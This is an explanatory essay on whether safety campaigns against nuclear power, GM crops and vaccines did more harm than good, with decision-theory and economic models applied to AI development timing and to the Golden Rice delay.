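# When safety campaigns stall useful technology: nuclear power, GM crops, vaccines and the case of AI

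## Nuclear power, GM crops and vaccines: the question in brief

Safety campaigns are organised efforts to persuade governments, companies or the public that a technology is dangerous and should be restricted, changed or stopped. Some campaigners have been right, such as those who warned about asbestos. Others have opposed technologies that most specialists now judge to do more good than harm, compared with what people would use instead. The most common examples are nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops and vaccines, and critics now cite them against people who warn about artificial intelligence. The question is whether people who warn of a technology's dangers can do more harm than the dangers would have done.

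### Two mistakes

People responding to a warning can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is a warning or restriction aimed at a danger that turns out to be absent or much smaller than feared. For example, if a head teacher closes a school because heavy snow is forecast and none falls, the pupils lose a day of lessons and some parents lose a day's pay. A missed danger is a real danger that people ignored or acted on too late, as when the school stays open and the snow leaves children stranded on buses.

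Without a better forecast, the teacher can make one mistake less often only by making the other more often. The teacher also has to decide the night before, so closing on a 40% chance of a blizzard may be sensible even if the morning turns out sunny. Likewise, it was not necessarily foolish to heed a warning that later proved false.

The harm from too little caution is often easier to see than the harm from too much. The victims of a reactor accident can be named, while the number of people who die because a cleaner power station never opened can only be estimated. Some critics conclude that officials are too cautious. But the victims of slow poisons are also hard to identify, and companies with something to sell press officials to be less cautious.

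### How a campaign can backfire

A campaign backfires when it causes harm that the campaigners did not intend, most directly by blocking benefits. Zilberman, Graff and colleagues (2015) argue in *The Political Economy of Biotechnology* that restrictive rules have confined GM crops mostly to animal feed and fibre, while hundreds of available traits that could help against pests, drought or poor nutrition go unused. Noack, Engist and colleagues (2024), in *Environmental Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops*, cite an estimate that taking a single new trait through regulation costs its developer more than 40 million US dollars. Few public institutes or small firms can afford that, so the cost helps a handful of large seed companies keep control of the market, which is one of the things opponents of GM crops object to.

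A campaign can also push people towards something worse. People who give up a technology seldom do without; they turn to a replacement, and the harm that the replacement does is called substitution harm. Coal in place of nuclear power is the standard example. (The pupils sent home from school may spend the day on an icy pond.)

Needless warnings can also damage credibility. If a school closes needlessly a few times, parents stop believing its messages and ignore the one that matters. Warnings about technology plausibly have the same effect, but it is hard to measure.

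Finally, campaigners can provoke organised opposition to any safety rule. Companies, farmers or users who feel under attack may band together and fight modest rules as hard as sweeping ones. A plausible guess is that blanket opposition, which targets a whole technology regardless of product, use or level of risk, provokes this more often than a targeted restriction, which limits only one product, use or capability.

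Safety campaigns can do harm even when the campaigners are right about the danger. For example, a reactor can have a real fault, but closing it can still cause deaths if a coal plant replaces it.

### Nuclear power

Commercial reactors date from the 1950s, and by the early 1970s utilities in many countries were ordering them in large numbers. American utilities had already begun cancelling orders when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. The accident released little radiation but shook public confidence. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded, and Italy shut its last reactor in 1990, partly in response. In March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan. Several governments then took reactors offline, and Germany eventually closed all of its own.

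World nuclear output kept growing after the first two accidents because plants already under construction continued to open into the 1990s, but growth then slowed. Nuclear power supplied 9% of the world's electricity in 2025, down from about 17% in the mid-1990s, according to *Global highlights for 2025* from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's own body. Output is at a record, but the rest of the electricity supply has grown faster. Green (2026), in *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight*, points out that output outside China is 14% below its 2006 level. Green is an anti-nuclear campaigner, but the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) also shows construction concentrated in China, which had nine of the ten construction starts in 2025. The other was in Russia.

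Some governments are now reversing course on nuclear power. *The Nuclear Renaissance* (Couture and van de Wiel, 2026) reports that Belgium's parliament scrapped its 2003 phase-out law in May 2025, and that the owner of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island plans to restart it in late 2027 to supply Microsoft. It also notes that earlier waves of enthusiasm produced little.

Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* (2020) gives the clearest safety comparison, counting deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour, roughly the electricity a European town of 150,000 people uses in a year. If that town ran on coal, about 25 people would die early every year. Oil would cause 18 early deaths a year and gas 3. Nuclear power would cause one death every 33 years, about the same as wind or solar given the uncertainty.

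These figures depend on the death tolls of two accidents. Our World in Data assumes 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima, nearly all of the latter from the strain of evacuation rather than radiation. Other estimates for Chernobyl are much higher. The World Health Organization suggested 4,000 in 2005, and some reports from the same period went up to 60,000. If 60,000 is right, a rough calculation from the same data puts nuclear power at about 0.7 deaths per terawatt-hour, a quarter of the figure for gas and a small fraction of the figure for coal. The coal figure is probably too low, because it is based on European plants with good pollution controls and on a 2007 study that predates later research that found air pollution more harmful.

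The main reservation about nuclear power is that its benefit depends on what it is compared with. It looks clearly net-beneficial against coal, which many countries burned in the 1970s and 1980s. It has no safety advantage over new wind and solar, so that comparison depends on cost and on supply on dark, windless days. Deaths per terawatt-hour also leave out nuclear weapons, and Couture and van de Wiel include the wish for an arsenal among the reasons some governments want reactors.

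### GM crops

Farmers began large-scale commercial planting of GM crops in 1996. By 2019 these crops covered 190 million hectares in 29 countries, about 13% of the world's arable land. Nearly all of that area is planted with soybean, maize, cotton or canola that has one or both of two traits. One lets the plant survive a weedkiller, and the other, which uses genes from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), makes it poisonous to certain insects.

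The European Union, by contrast, approved no new GM food for six years after April 1998. No law imposed the halt, and the EU denied that it existed. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization. USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* records that in 2006 the WTO panel found a general de facto moratorium that had caused undue delay. The panel dated the moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, although the end date is only the month in which the WTO set up the panel. Approvals resumed in May 2004 with a sweetcorn that companies could import but not grow, according to CORDIS's *Commission give the green light to GM crop*.

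According to *From 800 pages to 1* (2006), a summary of the interim ruling, the panel objected to the delay and to national bans that were not based on a proper risk assessment. It expressly did not examine whether the products were safe, or whether the EU had the right to require approval before sale, although supporters of GM crops sometimes cite the ruling as a verdict on safety.

In June 2026, the European Union loosened its rules for plants bred with newer gene-editing methods. Edited plants that meet criteria for equivalence to conventional plants follow a simplified path (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, 2026). Other edited plants stay under the GM rules (European Parliament, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*, 2026).

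The standard review of the evidence on GM crops is *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), by a twenty-member committee of the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States. The committee examined feeding trials, chemical composition and livestock health. It also compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people have eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, with trends in Britain and western Europe, where they mostly have not. It saw nothing in the figures for cancer, diabetes, autism or food allergies that pointed to GM food. The committee found no evidence that the GM foods on sale posed a higher health risk than their conventional counterparts, but conceded that any new food could have subtle effects that escape careful study. It also reported that farmers who adopted the crops had generally gained, though results varied a good deal. Noack and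 colleagues, reviewing the later evidence, report that researchers now broadly consider direct harm from eating GM crops negligible.

The reservations about GM crops concern the size of their benefits and the problems that have come with them. The National Academies found no sign in US government data that GM crops had substantially sped up the growth of yields. Weeds in many places have evolved resistance to glyphosate, the weedkiller that most GM crops tolerate, and some farmers have turned to dicamba, which can drift and damage a neighbour's fields. Noack and colleagues cite a study in which deforestation in Brazil rose in the areas that gained most from GM crops. Since the evidence covers mainly two traits, it cannot show whether a third is safe.

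### Vaccines

In 1974 doctors at a London children's hospital described a group of children who had developed neurological illness after the whooping cough vaccine. Newspapers and television took up the story, and many British parents refused the vaccine for several years. In 1998 the doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper in the medical journal *The Lancet* that described twelve children and suggested a link between the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Large studies found no link, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010. Vaccination had fallen in the meantime, and measles later returned.

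Unlike nuclear power and GM crops, the vaccines were already approved and available when their use fell. The decisions were mostly made by parents, whereas ministries and utilities decided about reactors and seeds. The loss is also easier to see, because doctors can compare cases of the disease in the same country before and after a scare, but nobody can count the output of an unbuilt reactor. It is easier to reverse too, since parents can resume vaccinating within a few years, while a lapsed reactor programme may take decades to rebuild.

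The best current estimate of what vaccines have achieved comes from *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* (Shattock, Johnson and colleagues, 2024). The study combined models for 14 diseases across 194 countries to compare the world since 1974, when the World Health Organization launched its global immunisation programme, with a hypothetical world without vaccination over the same period. By this estimate, vaccination prevented 154 million deaths, 146 million of them among children under five, and accounts for about 40% of the fall in infant mortality worldwide.

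That figure compares all vaccination with none, so it does not directly measure the effect of a scare that lowers uptake of one vaccine in one country. It is also a model estimate, and Shattock and colleagues caution that they could not include every source of uncertainty in the final numbers. More importantly, some warnings about particular vaccines have been true, even though vaccination as a whole has an excellent record. The oral polio vaccine can, very rarely, cause paralysis. In 1999 the maker of the first American rotavirus vaccine withdrew it after investigators linked it to a bowel obstruction in infants.

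### The AI case

Critics now say that people who warn about AI are repeating the mistakes of the campaigns against nuclear power and GM crops. The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It*, an opinion article, blames overstated fears of biotechnology for millions of deaths from malnutrition, and opposition to nuclear power for a catastrophic loss of carbon-free energy, without showing how it reached either conclusion. The article was prompted by an interview with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and did much to start the debate about AI risk. Bostrom worried about a "social stampede to say negative things about AI" and said it would be tragic never to develop advanced AI, but also said that concern about AI was still slightly too low. Some people who warn about AI want limits on dangerous capabilities, meaning specific things an AI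 system can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as giving real help in making a biological weapon, while others want to halt AI development altogether. Researchers can work out rates of harm for reactors, GM crops and vaccines from decades of use. The worst outcomes that people fear from AI have no such record, which weakens the comparison, because nobody can yet tell which of those warnings are false alarms and which are justified.

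### What each kind of evidence can show

Every estimate of the harm a safety campaign caused depends on a counterfactual, a judgement about what would have happened without the campaign. The kinds of evidence differ mainly in where that judgement comes from.

Decision theory can help determine when waiting is worthwhile, given the odds and the stakes, but it provides no historical evidence, so the odds must come from elsewhere. Modellers can estimate the lives lost to a late approval, as several have for Golden Rice, a GM rice that supplies vitamin A. Their estimates are only as good as their assumptions about what would have happened without the delay, including how many people would have eaten the rice.

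Natural experiments are events that change conditions for one group and not another, and studying them requires fewer guesses. When Germany closed reactors after Fukushima, economists could see which power stations made up the difference. This is good evidence of a closure's effects, but not of who brought it about. Disease records from the years after a vaccine scare have a similar strength, though other factors, such as better diagnosis and the natural cycle of epidemics, also affect the number of recorded cases.

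To judge what part campaigners played, historians have to compare countries where the movement was strong with countries where it was weak. There are few countries to compare, and they differ in many other ways. Reviewers of past warnings can estimate how often alarms turned out false, but the answer depends on which warnings they include, and a warning that people heeded in time can look false because the disaster never came.

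Surveys and experiments can test whether a warning about one danger turns people against a technology as a whole, but they usually measure opinions minutes or days after the warning, and policy takes years to shift. The record of AI advocacy is the most direct evidence on AI, since it covers what people asked for and how companies, governments and opponents responded, but it is only a few years long.

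## Theory: when waiting is worth its cost

The head teacher in the snow example has to weigh a lost day of lessons against the chance of stranded children. A simplified version of the same sum applies to any decision to hold back a technology. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, H the harm that waiting avoids if it is, and B the benefit that waiting gives up if it is not. Waiting pays when

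pH > (1 − p)B

and rearranging this gives the probability of danger above which waiting is worthwhile:

p* = B / (B + H)

If stranding the children would be ten times as bad as losing the lessons, the threshold p* is 1/11, or about 9%. If it would be a thousand times as bad, p* is about 0.1%. At the 9% threshold, closing on a 10% chance of a blizzard is the better choice, even though nine in ten such closures will be false alarms.

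Nobody can measure these quantities well for a new technology. Suppose two officials agree that a technology has a 2% chance of causing a disaster. One thinks the disaster would be ten times as large as the benefit, and should approve the technology because 2% is below the 9% threshold. The other thinks it would be a thousand times as large, and should hold the technology back because 2% is far above the threshold of 0.1%. When H is very large, the decision can also depend on whether the chance is one in 500 or one in 5,000, and evidence about an untried technology is never precise enough to distinguish the two.

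H and B are also easy to get wrong. H includes only the harm that waiting avoids, which may be much less than the harm people fear. If the harm from a disaster would be ten times as large as B, but waiting would prevent only a tenth of that harm, H equals B and the threshold rises from 9% to 50%. B should include any substitution harm.

### What waiting has to buy

Suppose a new drug will save 100 lives if it is safe and kill 500 people if it is not, and the chance that it is unsafe is 10%. Selling it now saves 40 lives on average (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500). If it is sold a year later, ten of the 100 people it could have saved die in the meantime. If nobody learns anything during that year, the average falls to 31 lives (0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 500), so waiting saves nine fewer lives.

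Now suppose researchers use the year to run a trial that shows for certain whether the drug is safe, and regulators approve it only if it is. The average rises to 81 lives (0.9 × 90). Even a trial with an 18% chance of spotting an unsafe drug would make up for the delay. Waiting is worthwhile if it brings information or protection, such as a trial, a vaccine or a better reactor design. Otherwise it only postpones the same risk.

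The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the general argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered wild land that a developer could build on now or later but that nobody could restore afterwards. They showed that a planner who expects to learn more should reduce the estimated benefits of building now, because building destroys the chance to act on what the planner learns. This holds even if the planner is not averse to risk. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value". In the drug example it is 50 lives, the difference between waiting with a trial and waiting without one, and the delay offsets nine of them.

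Option value favours whichever choice leaves more room to change course, though people often cite it as an argument for caution. Waiting a year leaves Arrow and Fisher's wild land intact, but it does not preserve the lives of the ten people who die while the trial runs. A child's death for lack of a product is as irreversible as the flooding of a valley. Agricultural economists have since applied an option model to Golden Rice, where delay causes losses of this kind. Delay can also remove future choices, as when a country stops ordering reactors and its engineers retire.

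Some information also comes only from using a technology. The trials of the withdrawn rotavirus vaccine were too small to establish its rare side effect, which investigators could do only once doctors were giving the vaccine to large numbers of infants. A complete halt would have prevented both the harm and the discovery. A limited, monitored release often provides most of the information while exposing far fewer people.

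### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules. The best-known weak version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This fits the threshold formula, since action can be justified even when p is well below 100%, and the words "cost-effective" mean that B still counts.

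Strong versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a technology, and forbid it until they have shown it is safe. In the formula, this amounts to setting B to zero. The threshold is then also zero, so any chance of harm justifies a ban.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) made the standard objection to the principle. Most decisions carry risks on every side, so the strong version, applied consistently, would forbid every option, including doing nothing. It would forbid nuclear power because of accidents, and it would also forbid the coal that a country without nuclear power would burn. Sunstein argued that the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice new and man-made hazards and overlook familiar and natural ones.

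Some philosophers have tried to rescue the principle by narrowing it. In *A Core Precautionary Principle*, Stephen Gardiner (2006) would apply it only where nobody can put reliable odds on the outcomes, people care little about the gains they would forgo, and the alternatives to caution could have unacceptable results. This answers Sunstein, but it also excludes much of what campaigners have used the principle for, including opposition to rice that supplies vitamin A, since parents whose children lack the vitamin care a great deal about getting it.

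### The ruin argument

Another way to narrow the principle is to reserve it for total and permanent loss. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, call this ruin, after the gambler who loses everything and cannot keep playing. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for harm that stays local, however bad, but reject it for harm that could spread through a whole system and be irreversible.

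One argument for treating ruin separately from other losses is that a small risk, taken repeatedly, adds up. If each attempt carries a one in 10,000 chance of ruin, the chance of ruin is about 63% after 10,000 attempts and more than 99% after 50,000. Ruin is also permanent, so Taleb and colleagues treat it as an infinite loss, and any non-zero chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit. Nobody can wait for clear evidence either, because it would come only once ruin had happened. People who distrust scientific models should therefore be more cautious, because greater uncertainty makes the worst outcomes more likely.

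Taleb and colleagues then sort technologies by whether the harm can spread. A reactor accident can be very large, but its effects stay within a region and scientists have studied them for decades, so governments can weigh the costs and benefits. They apply this reasoning only to nuclear power in small quantities, and would invoke the precautionary principle if there were enough reactors that the danger was no longer local. They also exempt vaccines, which they say pose no systemic risk.

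Taleb and colleagues put GM crops in the other category because the crops can breed with wild relatives, nobody can recall the genes once they spread, and maize and soybean end up in a large share of processed food. They also object to the speed of the change. Farmers who breed plants traditionally make small changes in one place, and the bad ones die out there, whereas a company can put the same new gene into fields across the world within a few years. They compare using GM crops against famine to playing Russian roulette to get out of poverty. They also point out that there are alternatives to Golden Rice for supplying vitamin A, such as adding it to ordinary foods.

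A common objection is that this reasoning can justify almost anything, as philosophers have long said of Pascal's wager, in which any chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. Taleb and colleagues try to avoid this by treating some risks as practically zero, because the earth has survived trillions of natural variations. The conclusion then depends on which risks count as zero, and someone who sees no realistic way for GM maize to end life on earth will include that one. Rejecting a technology may also carry a chance of ruin, for instance if a new plant disease threatened a staple crop and only genetic engineering could save it. Infinite losses on both sides do not cancel out, so the choice would again depend on comparing probabilities. Taleb and colleagues would rather remove the source of a threat, such as dependence on a single crop, than add a new technology to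 fight it, which is sensible when there is time.

Biologists have mostly disputed the claim that GM crops are fundamentally different from other crops. Since the mid-twentieth century, breeders have used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations in seeds, and farmers have grown the resulting crops widely with little alarm. The National Academies committee concluded that regulators should judge a new plant by its traits rather than by the method that produced it. Modified genes do escape into wild plants, but the known cases have caused weed problems and nothing close to ecological collapse.

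The safety record since 1996 is weaker evidence against a catastrophe than supporters of GM crops often suppose. Taleb and colleagues are right that surviving so far proves little about rare disasters, since thirty harmless years cannot, by themselves, rule out a yearly risk of several per cent. A catastrophe from GM crops is very unlikely mainly because most of these crops do badly outside a farmer's field, and the inserted genes make a particular protein whose effects researchers can test. The ruin argument is much stronger where nobody can explain why the worst case should not happen, which many people think is true of advanced AI.

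### Economic models of AI

Economists have built several models of how fast to adopt AI. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that raises productivity across many industries but may cause a disaster. People learn over time whether the danger is real, and some of the industries that have adopted the technology cannot switch back if it is. Because of this option value, it is best to adopt slowly at first and speed up as disaster comes to seem less likely. The model also implies that if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's power, faster progress is a reason to adopt more slowly.

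In this model, unregulated firms adopt too fast because they do not bear all of the damage. A uniform rule for every industry helps but is generally not enough, since some uses are more dangerous than others, which supports targeted restrictions. The case for going slowly depends on people learning as time passes. If most of the learning came from use, slow adoption would also slow learning.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024) weighs AI's economic benefits against the risk of extinction. In his simplest model, AI raises income by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can stop at any time and keep the income it has reached. Jones finds that it should stop once a year of life is worth more than ten years' consumption, a threshold equal to the growth rate divided by the annual risk. He assumes that a year of life is initially worth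 about six years' consumption. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, society should run AI for 40 years, by which time people would be about 55 times richer and the cumulative chance of extinction would be one in three. If the benefit of extra income falls somewhat faster than that, society should stop after four to five years, with a cumulative risk of about 4%.

Both assumptions about income are within the range economists commonly use, so we cannot tell from the model whether accepting a one in three chance of extinction is reasonable. The model does show that higher income alone is a poor reason to risk everyone's life, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more money. If AI also lengthens lives, Jones finds that society should accept much more risk, because the benefit is then measured in lives as well as money.

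### Superintelligence as surgery

Nick Bostrom has taken this last point furthest. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that building AI far more capable than people is more like having risky heart surgery than playing Russian roulette, because a patient who refuses the operation will die of the disease anyway. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing.

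The paper counts only people who are alive now. Bostrom calls this the person-affecting view and contrasts it with an impersonal view that also counts everyone who might live in the future. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that if the launch succeeds they would die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds today, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching immediately then increases average life expectancy as long as the chance that AI kills everyone is below 97%. In the threshold formula, waiting for ever avoids a loss of 40 years and gives up a gain of 1,360, so p* is 1,360/1,400. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

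These figures compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets the risk fall each year as researchers make AI safer, while people go on dying at the present rate of one in 40 a year. The best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk today, r is the rate at which safety work shrinks it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. The table gives some of Bostrom's results.

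| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% | Risk today 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
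| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years in the cell for a 95% risk and a 1% yearly fall. A reader found the mistake, and the formula gives 31.4.)

The top row is like the drug without a trial. Safety work achieves nothing there, so there is no point in waiting, even at a 95% risk. The longest waits come when the risk is high and falls slowly. In Bostrom's variations, caring less about the distant future generally lengthens the wait, and at a discount rate of 3% a year, it is best never to launch if the risk stays at 50%. Assuming that life after superintelligence would be twice as good shortens the wait. Old, sick and poor people should want an earlier launch than healthy and comfortable ones, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

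A more detailed version separates the years before anyone can build such a system from the period between building it and releasing it. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after the system is built, because researchers can then study it directly. In one scenario, building the system takes five years without deliberate delay, and the starting risk is 20%. The best plan is to build it as fast as possible and then pause for 1.3 years before release, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Adding safety tests replaces the fixed pause with a rule to launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing.

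He says that the models do not by themselves support any policy, and lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. People might pause too early, find it pointless and refuse to pause later. Development might move to military programmes or to less careful countries. A temporary ban might become permanent. The paper gives no odds for any of these. He is least worried about a leading company using its head start for extra safety work, because that pause ends when a rival catches up.

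### Objections to Bostrom's model

Most critics object that the formula leaves out future people. Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, points out that Bostrom's earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who could live in the future. In 2003 Bostrom argued that on the impersonal view even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Counting only people alive today limits the harm in the formula to 40 years per person, which is why the threshold is so high. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argued that by the same reasoning every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality.

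Bostrom replied on the forum that the person-affecting view is not his whole position. He thinks it may be one part of a sensible mixture of views, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about living citizens than about all possible future people, which is a fair description of public spending. But few people are indifferent to human extinction, and giving future generations a little weight changes the results a great deal. One forum reader reran the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years. By Bostrom's formula, the longer wait would cut the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%.

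Critics also say the model ignores what people want. Häggström doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in exchange for living to 1,000, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, complained on the forum that Bostrom's patient has no say in whether to have the surgery. Bostrom answered that a patient can use an analysis of the odds no matter who makes the final decision. That is true of surgery, but the analogy is weakest on consent, because a patient can refuse an operation and nobody could opt out of a superintelligence that a company or government had launched.

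Other forum critics think the model leaves out important outcomes. A superintelligence controlled by a few people might make life worse than death for everyone else, which would add to the harm but not the benefit. Medicine might also slow ageing without superintelligence. The paper finds that a sharp fall in death rates would make the best pauses longer, but it does not estimate how likely such a fall is. Bostrom agreed that better life-extending medicine would be a good reason to wait longer. He thought AI short of superintelligence might help produce it, which he saw as another reason to start any pause as late as possible.

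## Models of what delay cost: Golden Rice and the reactors not built

In the drug example, a year's delay cost ten lives because that was one of the assumptions. For a real technology, the number depends on what people would have done with a product they never had, so nobody can observe it. Modellers estimate it by multiplying several quantities:

L = N × u × (e − a) × T

L is the number of lives lost to the delay, N is the number of people at risk, and u is the share of them who would have used the product. The product would have cut each user's yearly risk of death by e, and whatever they used instead cut it by a. The delay lasted T years.

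Suppose a million children are at risk and 20% of them would have eaten a new food. The food would have prevented four deaths a year per thousand users, while the vitamin capsules they took instead prevented one. A ten-year delay then resulted in 6,000 additional deaths. If the capsules had worked as well as the food, the delay would have caused no additional deaths.

Statisticians can often measure N, and trials can sometimes measure e. Nobody can measure u for a product that is not on sale, and T depends on a judgement about when the product would otherwise have been ready. Errors also multiply, so if a modeller sets u, T and the net health effect each a third too high, the answer is about 2.4 times too large.

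### What Golden Rice is

Rice plants make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, in their leaves but not in the grain. In 1999 the biologists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer inserted genes that made the grain produce it too, which turned the grain yellow. They hoped to help children who eat little but rice. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) report in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. The deficiency also weakens the immune system, so more children die of measles and diarrhoea.

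How much the rice would help each child depends on how much beta-carotene it contains and how well the body converts it to vitamin A. The original rice had about 1.6 micrograms per gram. A two-year-old needs roughly 400 micrograms of vitamin A a day, and nutritionists often assume that the body needs 12 units of beta-carotene to make one of vitamin A. On those figures, the child would have to eat 3 kg of rice a day, the amount Greenpeace cited in 2005 when campaigning against the rice. By then, scientists at the seed company Syngenta had replaced one of the genes and raised the beta-carotene content up to 23-fold. A later study in adults found that the body needed about four units of beta-carotene from Golden Rice to make one of vitamin A. At that rate, a child eating rice with 35 micrograms per gram would need less than 50 grams a day.

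The rice that regulators eventually approved has only a few micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, so neither extreme describes it. At four micrograms per gram, the child would need about 400 grams of uncooked rice to meet the requirement, so the rice can supply only part of it. The US Food and Drug Administration raised no safety objection in 2018 but noted that the beta-carotene content was too low to justify a nutrition claim on American labels.

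Wesseler and Zilberman also cite a trial in Chinese children that found Golden Rice to be as good a source of vitamin A as beta-carotene in oil. The journal retracted that paper in 2015 because the researchers could not show that they had obtained proper consent from the parents. Nobody showed that the measurements were wrong, but the affair damaged trust in the project.

### The estimate for India

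Critics of anti-GM campaigns most often cite an estimate of the losses from delaying Golden Rice by the agricultural economists Wesseler and Zilberman. It starts from the roughly 2.3 million disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) that India loses to vitamin A deficiency each year. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. Wesseler and Zilberman used the more pessimistic of two scenarios from an earlier study, in which Golden Rice would prevent about 204,000 DALYs a year, or 9% of the total, and assumed that the rice could have been on sale in 2002.

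Over ten years, 204,000 DALYs a year adds up to just over 2 million. The published figure of 1.4 million is lower because Wesseler and Zilberman discount later years by 3% a year. Their figure is the difference between a programme starting in 2002 and an identical one starting in 2012. Since farmers would take up the rice gradually, some of that loss falls after 2012, although the paper describes it as life years lost over the past decade.

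Counted in lives, the loss is smaller than a figure in the millions may suggest. In the Indian data, vitamin A deficiency accounts for about 71,600 child deaths a year. If Golden Rice cut these deaths by 9%, it would save about 6,400 children a year, or 64,000 over a decade.

The money figure comes from a different calculation. Wesseler and Zilberman value each DALY at 500 dollars, which makes the programme worth about 2.76 billion dollars after costs of 20 million. To explain why a government would turn that down, they conclude that officials must have expected approval to cause some other loss, such as environmental damage or fewer votes, and they calculate how large that expected loss must have been.

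Wesseler and Zilberman assume that officials expected to learn in about ten years whether their fears were justified, and saw a 50% chance that they were unfounded. Waiting would then have been worth about $1.07 billion, because the government could still approve the rice later if the fears proved unfounded. Approving at once was worth $2.76 billion minus the feared cost, so waiting was the better choice only if that cost was at least $1.7 billion, or $199 million a year over ten years. Wesseler and Zilberman call this the economic power of the opposition.

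The calculation includes the option value of waiting, so a feared cost counts for more when officials expect an answer soon and would lose little by waiting for it. By the paper's formula, a dollar of feared cost counts as 1.63 dollars if the answer will take ten years on average and 1.94 dollars if it will take one. Opponents therefore gain most by raising a new doubt just before a decision, whether or not the doubt is well founded.

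### What Wesseler and Zilberman measured and what they assumed

The figure of 2.3 million DALYs comes from health surveys, but it also depends on how many child deaths researchers attribute to vitamin A deficiency. The best evidence on this is a trial of about a million children in northern India, published in *The Lancet* in 2013. Deaths were 4% lower among the half who were given vitamin A capsules every six months, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the results were pooled with those of earlier trials, the reduction was about 11%. Some nutritionists doubt that as many children received their capsules as the organisers reported. But if extra vitamin A saves fewer Indian children than people thought, Golden Rice would also save fewer, and the estimate may be too high.

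The 9% is a projection for a product that was not on the market. It depends on how many farmers would plant the rice, how many deficient families would eat it, and how much beta-carotene would survive storage and cooking. Wesseler and Zilberman chose a deliberately low figure and left out some possible benefits, such as less stunted growth. In the optimistic scenario, the feared cost rises from 1.7 billion to 11.6 billion dollars.

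The 199 million dollar figure is inferred entirely from the fact that India had not approved the rice. Nobody asked Indian officials what they feared. The result also depends on how the model treats uncertainty. If officials were sure the feared harms would not occur and merely took ten years to decide, the total falls from 1.7 billion to about 700 million dollars. The calculation also assumes that India decided not to approve the rice, but if no finished variety was ready for regulators to assess, the government had not rejected anything.

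### Was the rice ready in 2002?

In *Disembedding Grain* (2016), the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued that Golden Rice was still not ready. They wrote that breeders at the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines were still trying to put the trait into varieties that farmers would want to grow, and that the test plants yielded less than ordinary rice. The developers had not yet asked Philippine regulators for permission to grow it commercially. Protesters had torn up a trial plot in August 2013, but this was one of several sites, and Stone and Glover found little support for the claim that activists had delayed the rice.

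Later research supports them about yields. Developers of GM crops usually choose one "event", meaning one insertion of the new genes, and cross it into many local varieties. The event that IRRI took furthest did poorly in field trials, and the institute switched to another. Indian breeders later found a likely reason. The new genes had landed inside a gene the plant needs for normal growth, and the plants came out pale and stunted.

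In *Golden Rice*, a reply to their critics, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) defended 2002 as the date experienced breeders had expected at the time. They blamed the rules for much of the delay since. Regulators assess each event separately, and each assessment is expensive, so the developers bred a single event into one variety after another. Testing many events side by side would have been faster but too expensive under these rules.

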